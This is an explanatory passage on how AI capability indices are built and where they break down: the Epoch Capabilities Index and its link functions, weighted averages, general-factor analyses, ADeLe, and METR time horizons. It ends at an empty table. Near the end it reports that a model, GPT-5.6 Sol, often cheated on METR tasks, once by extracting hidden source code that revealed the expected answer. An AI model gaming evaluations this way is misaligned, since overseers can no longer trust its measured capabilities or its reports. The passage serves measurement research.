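One commenter on the essay asked what evidence would show that these problems matter in practice. Epoch's index depends on a link function, a curve that converts the gap between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty into an expected score. The commenter suggested refitting the index with other common link functions to see whether its apparent speed-up in 2024 remains. Another suggestion was to score each model only on benchmarks older than the model.

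Lewis replied that he expected the speed-up to remain under a different link function, and to shrink only slightly with older benchmarks. He would take its disappearance as strong evidence that the speed-up wasn't real. But he wouldn't take its persistence as proof, because the usual alternative link functions still assume that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. If the shape can change gradually as benchmarks get harder, that change can compensate for almost any stretching of the scale.

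The commenter's tests are worth running because a finding that depends on an arbitrary modeling choice isn't very useful. But Lewis is right that refitting only tests whether a result holds across the scales researchers happened to try. The scores alone can't show that any of those scales has equal steps.

A critic can always propose another scale. Lewis suggests responding by asking how much distortion it would take to remove a result. A large speed-up is weak evidence if slight changes to the curves can produce or erase it, but much stronger evidence if erasing it takes huge distortions that don't appear in the benchmark data.

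The same question has a simple answer for a single jump. In the series of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 80, the last year's rise was four times the trend. To make the jump vanish, each point above 40 would have to be worth only a quarter as much as a point below it. In general, the factor is:

- distortion needed = 1 + (jump in years ÷ years since the last record)

For nuclear weapons, which came 6,800 years ahead of the trend and three years after the previous record, the factor is more than 2,000. For the Pyramid of Djoser, which came about 8,500 years ahead of the trend, it is only about seven, because the previous record was 1,350 years old. Measurements in meters and kilograms don't need an allowance for uneven units, but an AI index does. A model that arrives six months after the last record and one year ahead of the trend has a factor of three, and it is easy to believe that a benchmark point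 represents three times as much capability in one part of the scale as in another.

The factor can mislead when records come very close together. A model released a week after the previous record has a factor of 11 if it is only ten weeks ahead of the trend, and an accident of release dates could produce that lead. The factor is more informative when records are far enough apart that the timing of a single release makes little difference.

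## Combining many benchmarks into one index

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability, because weak models all score close to zero on a hard test and strong models all score close to 100% on an easy one. Most AI benchmarks therefore stop distinguishing the best models within a few years, and sometimes within months. Researchers then move on to harder tests, which older models may never have taken, so no single test covers a long stretch of AI progress.

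The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one long scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it, which is closely related to item response theory. That theory comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams.

### From a table of scores to one number

The method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most of the table is empty. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 results, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible. Some results came from Epoch AI's own tests and the rest from outside sources.

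Each model gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D, on the same scale as C, and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then:

- expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This link function is the S-shaped logistic curve. A model's expected score is near zero when its capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, and near 100% when its capability is far above. The slope sets how quickly the score climbs in between. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%.

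Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so a computer searches for the values that bring the expected scores closest to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues minimized the squared errors, plus a small penalty on very large values. They left out release dates and amounts of computing, so the method doesn't force newer models to rank higher. It does assume that one number can adequately describe each model's capability, although models are stronger in some fields than in others.

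### How overlapping models link the tests

Suppose an old benchmark and a newer, harder one both have a slope of 1. Model P has a score only on the old benchmark, model R only on the new one, and model Q on both.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| R | Not tested | 73% | 4 |

If we set the old benchmark's difficulty at 0, P's score of 50% means its capability is also 0. Q's 88% puts it two units higher, at 2. Q scored 27% on the new benchmark, which puts it one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so that difficulty is 3. R's 73% puts it one unit above that, at 4. P and R never took the same test, but because Q took both, we can calculate that R is four units above P.

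When only one model links two benchmarks, a single odd score can distort the estimates. If Q had scored 20% on the new benchmark instead of 27%, the benchmark's difficulty would rise to 3.4 and R's capability to 4.4, even though R's score stayed the same. The more models take both tests, the less one odd result matters. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

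### The current version

Epoch now fits the curve with Bayesian statistics, which gives a range of plausible values for each unknown instead of a single best one. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's published ECI is the mean of its range, and a 90% interval shows the uncertainty.

Epoch starts by treating all capabilities and difficulties between −50 and 50, on a provisional scale, as equally likely, then uses the scores to narrow these ranges. Actual scores scatter around the curve, more widely on some benchmarks than on others, so Epoch also estimates the noise for each benchmark. The noise is largest at an expected score of 50% and shrinks toward 0% and 100%. At 90%, the typical scatter is 60% as large as at 50%.

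A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. Once it qualifies, all its scores count, including those near 0% or 100%.

Finally, Epoch converts the provisional values to the published scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. These two scores are fixed and have no uncertainty, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch gives OpenAI's o1 an ECI of 142.7, with an interval from 140.9 to 143.7. The next model to set a record, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, has an ECI of 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The intervals overlap, so the real gain could be much larger than two points or close to zero.

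### What the scores leave undetermined

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each difference C − D unchanged, so it changes no expected score. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes has no effect either. Ho and colleagues therefore had to fix two values. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1, which left 253 unknowns: 179 capabilities, 37 difficulties and 37 slopes.

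On that scale, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65, which means little by itself. Ho and colleagues suggest comparing gaps in capability with the gap between two familiar models. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini was about half as far above GPT-4 as GPT-5 was. Epoch's two anchors also give readers a familiar gap for comparison. One unit on the paper's scale equals roughly 24 ECI points.

A mistake in the anchors is easy to correct. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* notes that Anthropic, which has its own version of the index, at first assigned 130 to a later update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original. On Ho and colleagues' values, this mistake would make every gap nearly a quarter larger if GPT-5 stayed at 150. But a jump measured in years of progress would stay the same, as it would under any uniform stretching of the scale.

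The link function is a more serious choice because it affects the relative size of the gaps. With a slope of 1, the logistic curve treats the rises from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% as equal gains in capability. The scores can't show whether that is right. To see why, replace every capability C with K = e^C and every difficulty D with H = e^D. The formula becomes:

- expected score = 1 / (1 + (H / K)^α)

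Every expected score is unchanged. But P, Q and R, which had capabilities of 0, 2 and 4, now have 1, 7.4 and 54.6. The two gains were equal on the original scale, but now the second is more than seven times the first. Steady growth has become exponential, and no benchmark score could be evidence for one description over the other.

On any one benchmark, each extra ECI point multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by the same factor. Epoch AI's slope for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, is 0.21, so a ten-point rise multiplies that ratio by about eight, whether it is from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150. Epoch describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory these two rises should be equally "impressive", but that is a judgment about capability and doesn't follow from the formula.

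Lewis points out that the factor would be the same on every benchmark only if all the benchmarks had the same slope, which they don't. The method also assumes that all the curves have the same shape. Without that assumption, it would become something like Mokken scaling and would show only the order of the models.

Ho and colleagues tested the choice of curve by replacing the S-curve with a clipped straight line, on which the score rises in proportion to C − D until it reaches 100% and then stays there. The two fitted about equally well. The line accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores (R²) and the S-curve for 86.4%, but AIC and BIC, two other common measures of fit, favored the S-curve.

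The data therefore don't single out the logistic curve, and the choice of curve matters most near the ends of a benchmark. A rise from 88% to 95% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 73% on the logistic curve, but less than a third as much on the straight line.

But this comparison can't show which spacing is right, because Ho and colleagues compared how well the two curves predict scores, not how far the models' capabilities moved. Both curves are also nearly straight in the middle, so they space models with middling scores in much the same way. The exponential scale would make the latest gains look many times larger, yet no measure of fit can rule it out, because it makes the same predictions as the S-curve and would therefore have the same R².

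Lewis calculates that models' ECI values have a correlation of about 0.97 with their ranking from worst to best. The ranking therefore gives much the same broad picture of progress, even though it contains no information about spacing. But it can't show a jump, because that depends on the size of a particular gap and a ranking makes every gap the same size.

### GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5

Ho and colleagues estimated a larger gain in capability from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the later step less impressive. In a fit that included older models, they estimated capabilities of 1.01 for GPT-3, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting. The gain was therefore about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

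They offer two possible explanations. The first is that OpenAI released many more notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o and o3, than between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so users received the later improvement in smaller steps. Someone who was using o3, which scored 2.48, gained only 0.13 units by moving to GPT-5. The second is that the estimates for early models are unreliable because so few results exist for them. Epoch AI also advises caution about ECI values from before 2023.

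The spacing of the scale could also explain the disagreement. If we replace each capability C with −e^(−C), the models stay in the same order, but the top of the scale is more compressed. GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 move to −0.364, −0.198 and −0.074, which makes the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 about a third larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If we change the curve to match, every expected score stays the same, so people who considered GPT-4 the bigger advance were not contradicting the benchmark results.

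The installments explanation applies on any scale that preserves the models' ranking. Because o3 ranks between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the step from o3 to GPT-5 is smaller than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

### Missing, repeated and changing benchmarks

The ECI is least reliable at the top of the scale, where a new jump would appear. It needs benchmarks on which the newest models get middling scores, and there may be too few of these. Near 100%, small differences in score imply large differences in capability. With a slope of 1, a rise from 95% to 99% implies the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 84%. A few mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%, which can hide a gain of that size.

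Most models score near zero on very hard benchmarks, and such scores fit a wide range of difficulties. Ho and colleagues think they somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. When stronger models get higher scores, the estimated difficulty can fall, and the estimated capabilities that depend on it will shift too. Epoch's entry rule can also exclude a very strong model, because one that scores above 90% on nearly everything won't have four scores in the required range.

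A model's score also depends on which subjects the index covers. The general index has almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch added 34 of them to build a separate index for that field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* also recalculates each model's capability from only its mathematics or programming results. For example, a model with a general ECI of 155 might have a mathematics ECI of 160. If the general index included more mathematics tests, this same model would score higher on it.

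Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves has the same kind of effect. Each model then has two results from the same questions instead of one, so the benchmark gets double weight. Suppose one benchmark alone would put a model at 150 and another, with equal weight, would put it at 140. The model's overall value would be about 145, but splitting the benchmark it does better on would raise this to about 147. Fitting the curve to individual questions would avoid the problem, but for many benchmarks only the overall scores are available.

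FrontierMath may get extra weight because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists it four times. Epoch separates the hardest tier from the other three and includes an old and a new version of each part. How much extra weight it gets depends on how many models have results on more than one of the four entries.

Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together, so new results for one model can change the values of others. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 results from earlier years, GPT-4 moved from 1.60 to 1.62 and GPT-5 from 2.65 to 2.61. The gap between them shrank by 0.06 units, or about 6%. Frontier models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, so this is a little over a month of progress. That hardly affects a long trend, but it could matter when measuring a jump equal to only a few months of progress.

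The overall trend is less sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues dropped some benchmarks at random and refitted their model to the rest, repeating this 100 times. The median rate of improvement was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. However, every selection came from the same pool, so this test can't detect a bias that the whole pool shares.

One such bias could arise if developers train their models to score highly on well-known tests. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading AI companies had used to report their models' performance with benchmarks that none of them had used. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. This difference could easily be due to chance.

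### A weighted average instead

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines benchmarks more simply. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of a model's scores on a chosen set of tests. The weights show how much each test counts, and splitting a test in two doesn't change how much it counts overall if each half gets half the weight. Adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the others.

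But averages are comparable only if all the models were given the same tests. In the earlier example, if Q had not been tested on the new benchmark, its average would have been 88%, above R's 73%, although R is the stronger model. Artificial Analysis therefore has to run every test on every model or estimate the missing results. It has labeled the scores of some models, especially older ones, as estimates.

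The set of tests also has to change as tests become too easy for models. By September 2026, the index had reached version 4.3. Changing the tests can alter the relative size of the gains, just as changing the questions within one benchmark can. Suppose version 1 of an index averages tests S and T, and version 2 replaces S with a harder test, U.

| Model | Test S | Test T | Test U | Version 1 (S and T) | Version 2 (T and U) |
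|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 80% | 40% | 10% | 60 | 25 |
| Middle | 90% | 50% | 20% | 70 | 35 |
| Newest | 95% | 60% | 45% | 77.5 | 52.5 |

All three models score lower in version 2, though none has become less capable. The previous model's gain is 10 points in both versions, but the newest model's gain is 7.5 points in version 1 and 17.5 in version 2, so progress appears to slow down in version 1 and speed up in version 2.

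The ECI fits old and new benchmarks together and estimates how much harder the new ones are, so it doesn't need a new scale whenever the tests change. But that estimate depends on the assumed curve, which is harder to check than a list of weights.

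## Whether benchmark scores reflect one general factor

An index such as the ECI gives each model a single number, although its benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, science and much else. This is reasonable only if models that do well on one kind of test also tend to do well on the others. They mostly do. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was only slightly higher for benchmarks in the same category (0.79) than for those in different categories (0.68).

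Similarly, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed this in 1904 and proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, explains the pattern. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary of the scores, which is well established, from *g* as a real capacity that causes them, which several theories of intelligence deny.

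If one capacity drives all of a model's benchmark scores, a jump in an index of those scores is a jump in that capacity, but if the index only summarizes many separate abilities, the same jump could come from just one of them.

### Components, factors and shares of variance

Suppose four models take three tests and get these percentages.

| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
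| A | 24 | 26 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 38 | 32 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 52 | 58 | 70 | 60 |
| D | 86 | 84 | 70 | 80 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the three scores with one weighted sum, called the first component, using the weights that preserve as much of the difference between models as possible. In this table those weights are equal, so the first component is equivalent to the average.

Each test has an average score of 50. The squared distances of the scores from 50 add up to 6,640, which is the total variation in the table. If we predict every score from the model's average alone, the squared errors add up to 640, so the first component explains about 90% of the variance.

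A second component, which contrasts programming with the other two subjects, accounts for nearly all the remaining variance. B and C do better at programming than expected from their averages, and A and D do worse.

Factor analysis is similar to PCA, but it assumes that part of each score is specific to one test, perhaps because of an unusual answer format. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that factor analysis separates this part from what the tests share. Because PCA doesn't separate them, it usually attributes more of the variance in scores to the general factor.

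A share of 90% describes only these four models on these three tests, and doesn't mean that 90% of capability is general. Even unrelated scores can produce a large first component, especially when there are few models. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models on five tests, the first component explained at least 58% of the variance in one shuffle out of twenty. Researchers therefore keep only the components that are larger than those from random data, a check called parallel analysis.

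### One factor or three

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), the first factor analysis of language models, found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. All the models were older than GPT-4. The researchers interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next piece of a text). The three factors explained 82% of the variance, but the sample was small and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards of social science.

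Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and removed near-copies, which left 591. On 12 tests, they found a general factor and a smaller factor for knowledge, reading and writing. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that the general factor explained 66% of the variance. In people, the figure is usually 40% to 50%.

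These two results are closer than they sound. If *n* tests have an average correlation of *r*, the first principal component must explain at least this share of the variance:

- minimum share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

The 27 tasks in Burnell and colleagues' data had an average correlation of 0.56, so a single principal component would explain at least 58% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac's tests had an average correlation of 0.73, which gives a minimum of 75%. This is higher than their 66% because PCA also counts variance specific to each test. Burnell and colleagues' three factors were also correlated with one another. Both datasets are consistent with models differing mainly in overall strength and less in their particular strengths.

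Later studies found much the same. According to Kearns, a 2024 analysis by Ruan and colleagues of 77 models on seven benchmarks found that the first component explained about 80% of the variance and the first three together explained 96.7%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor in data from Artificial Analysis. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found one even in tests of creativity, and it remained strong after the researchers controlled for abstract reasoning.

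| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | About 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative fields | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different models, tests and methods. There are also signs of smaller factors. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but up to three components were larger than chance would produce. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single general factor, but also some links between tests that it didn't explain. For example, models that did better than the general factor predicted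 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, often did so on another knowledge test, MMLU-Pro.

### "Claudiness"

The most direct check on the ECI is Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which applies PCA to the scores behind the index. The first component explained about half the variance, and all its weights were positive, so a higher score on any benchmark raised a model's value on that component. Epoch had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which may have exaggerated the pattern.

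A second component was borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or carries out long tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

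Epoch AI describes two situations that could produce such a strong first component, and benchmark scores would look much the same in both. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them at once.

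Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and on tasks that models carry out independently, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A single borderline component can't settle the matter, but this one fits Anthropic's aims.

### Why tests can agree without a single ability

Steady progress can make unrelated abilities look like a single ability. Suppose two models come out each year. In year 1, one scores 20 in mathematics and 30 in programming, and the other scores 30 and 20. In each of the next two years, a similar pair scores 25 points higher on both tests than the previous year's pair.

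Across all six models, the correlation between the two tests is 0.89 and the first component explains 94% of the variance. But within every year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at programming. The strong general factor comes entirely from comparing newer models with older ones.

Real samples often cover long periods. Epoch AI warns that models released far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Its example is METR's time horizons, which run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Krakauer tested how much this matters by subtracting a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark's scores. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, still far above chance. Release dates therefore inflate the general factor but don't fully account for it.

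Model size and training compute also raise many scores together. Kearns analyzed 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks and concluded that the dominant factor was probably a stand-in for size. When Kearns added the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) to the analysis, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the general factor rose strongly with size among more than 4,000 open models.

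The general factor could still be real, because making a model larger may make it more capable in general. Size also explained only about a quarter of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor, so something else must account for the rest.

Changes that help on some tests and hurt on others are better evidence against a single ability, because one ability can't go up and down at the same time. After adjusting for general capability, Hardy and colleagues found that several training and formatting choices that helped models follow instructions were associated with weaker results on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. In Burnell and colleagues' data, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text. Most likely, scores reflect a strong common influence as well as abilities that developers can improve separately.

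In Krakauer's data, the general factor explained 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to companies specializing. With only seven models in each group, however, it could easily reflect which models were in the sample. In both periods, the second component was no larger than would be expected by chance.

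### Putting people on the same scale

A single scale works less well when people take the tests too. Most people solve the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI almost perfectly but score close to chance on GPQA. Many models do the opposite. A scale with one difficulty for each benchmark has to rank either the puzzles or the science questions as harder, and either ranking will be wrong for many test-takers.

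One extension of the ECI therefore estimates four abilities for each model and for several groups of people. Judging by the benchmarks most closely tied to them, the abilities are solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long tasks, and answering the kind of questions found in older benchmarks. Each benchmark has a separate weight for each ability. This version predicts scores left out of the fit much better than a one-ability version.

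A single human baseline would mislead, because whether AI has passed the human level depends on the ability and on which people it is compared with. As of late August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge and reasoning. They were roughly level with skilled generalists on long tasks. On abstract puzzles, they were probably ahead of the average person but behind experts.

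The scores alone did not determine the four abilities. Only 6% of the possible results existed, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers added two assumptions. The first was that experts are at least as good as less expert people at everything. The second was that new models in a family usually improve on earlier ones, and improve more when more time has passed. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six, putting the best models below the average person on abstract puzzles.

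The assumption about time could also smooth out part of a real jump, because it pulls the estimates for models with few test results toward steady improvement.

### Abilities fixed in advance

Factor analysis can find an ability only if the models in the sample differ in it. The ADeLe Team, which develops rating scales for AI tests, points out that an ability all the models share, or all lack, won't appear as a factor. So the factors can change when a new generation of models arrives, even if the tests stay the same.

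The team's alternative, ADeLe, starts with 18 abilities chosen in advance, such as attention, comprehension and knowledge of the natural sciences. Written rules for each ability describe how to rate a question's demand for it. Testing a model on questions with different ratings shows how its success rate falls as the demands rise.

These profiles can predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly. The ADeLe Team tested the predictions for 15 models on tasks it had not used to build the profiles. Given one question a model got right and one it got wrong, the method assigned a higher chance of success to the first 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

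ADeLe's levels keep the same meaning when a new model comes out, which makes comparisons over time easier. But the levels depend on human judgment, and a step between low levels may not equal a step between high ones. The team has also called for a new version because much stronger models have been released since it developed the first in early 2025.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points, so a score of 100% means AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human test scores.

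| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points, but the gains were very uneven. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, in which GPT-4 scored zero. A score based only on the other eight abilities would have risen by 25 points, from 34% to 59%. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, and different weights would also change the size of the increase.

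Both models also scored zero for storing long-term memories. A list of abilities fixed in advance makes this gap visible, but a factor analysis of just these two models could not have found the ability, because they don't differ in it.

### How one ability can create or hide a jump

Suppose an index combines reasoning and programming, and models have been gaining 10 points a year in each. A year after the last record, a new model gains the usual 10 points in reasoning but 40 in programming. The size of the jump in the index depends on the weight given to programming.

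| Weight of programming | Gain in the index | Jump beyond the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 points | 0.3 years |
| 50% | 25 points | 1.5 years |
| 90% | 37 points | 2.7 years |

An index that gives programming a high weight shows a large general jump even though reasoning is exactly on trend, while an index that gives it a low weight barely shows the jump in programming.

Factor analysis gives a test a large weight if its scores rise and fall with those of the other tests, regardless of how important the ability is. A test of an unusual new ability may therefore get a small weight because it measures something different. If later models improve on that ability along with everything else, the weight may grow, and the measured size of the original jump will change when researchers recalculate the index.

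The choice of tests can change the weights too. In Krakauer's analysis of five tests, the programming test HumanEval had a weight of 0.45, about the same as the others. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro, HumanEval's weight dropped to 0.20, so the same gain in programming would have counted for much less. Only nine models had scores on all six tests, compared with 19 for the original five, so some of the change may come from the smaller sample.

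Fixed weights prevent such shifts, but a model that already has the maximum score can still improve without its score rising. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, which only goes up to the level of a well-educated adult.

How researchers extract the general factor matters most for the best models, which are the ones that would produce a new jump. Hardy and colleagues found that ranking open models by the general factor gave broadly similar results to ranking them by overall leaderboard score, except at the frontier. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top tenth when ranked by the general factor, but only one model stayed in the top 1%.

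Recalculating an index with a different group of related tests left out each time can show how broad a jump was. If the jump disappears without the programming tests, it was mainly a jump in programming. If it remains whichever group is left out, the improvement was broad, although it could have come from developers working on many separate abilities at once.

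## Task length as a unit of capability

METR measures AI capability in minutes instead of index points. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon measures the person's working time, not how long the model can work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

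### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing financial trades, with a target of 30 times the original speed.

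The procedure has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average. If nobody succeeded, METR estimates the length.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
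4. The length at which this curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The formula for the curve is:

- success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.87, the model should succeed at 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

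The ECI uses the same logistic curve. But Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, while METR sets each task's difficulty in advance, based on how long people took to complete it.

### What the minutes measure

Minutes are a real unit of task length, but doubling a model's horizon doesn't necessarily double its capability, because the minutes measure how long people took to do the tasks.

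A task's length depends first on whose time METR uses. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A fix that takes a maintainer ten minutes could therefore count as a task of 50 minutes to three hours. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, so METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

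A model's time horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, although both doubled at nearly the same pace. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

The choice of tasks affects what an increase in the horizon means. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty for AI to human time, instead of assuming that every doubling of length adds the same difficulty. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes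 to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A small improvement that moves a model across this flat stretch can look like a jump when measured in minutes. GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes lies inside it, and Nguyen and Fithian suggest that the step from 4 to 15 minutes may be quite small. Their difficulty scale depends on a logistic curve, so its spacing isn't the only correct one either. But their estimates predicted results left out of the fit better than the standard method did, which is a good reason not to treat every doubling in task length as an equal gain.

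### The series and its ceiling

The values below come from different versions of METR's test, so small differences between them mean little. The GPT-4 figure is Nguyen and Fithian's.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
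| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the frontier horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's enlarged test of January 2026, changed this estimate only slightly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's new doubling times as 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023.

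Estimates for individual models are far less certain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At one doubling every 131 days, going from the lower end to the upper end would take 15 months.

In May 2026, METR added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so once a model succeeds at most of the long ones, there is little data to show where its success rate falls to 50%, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed curve.

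In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake of this kind in its fitting procedure. A penalty on steep curves had made all the curves slightly too shallow. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the strongest models' horizons were inflated. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models.

METR (2026) then tested how much other choices mattered for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time. Excluding publicly available tasks reduced its horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few research tasks on which it did very well. METR also altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better, because removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the best-fitting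 curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. METR replies that estimates from reasonable alternative methods mostly stay within the published intervals, and that the selection of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed another difficulty because it often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways.

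| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
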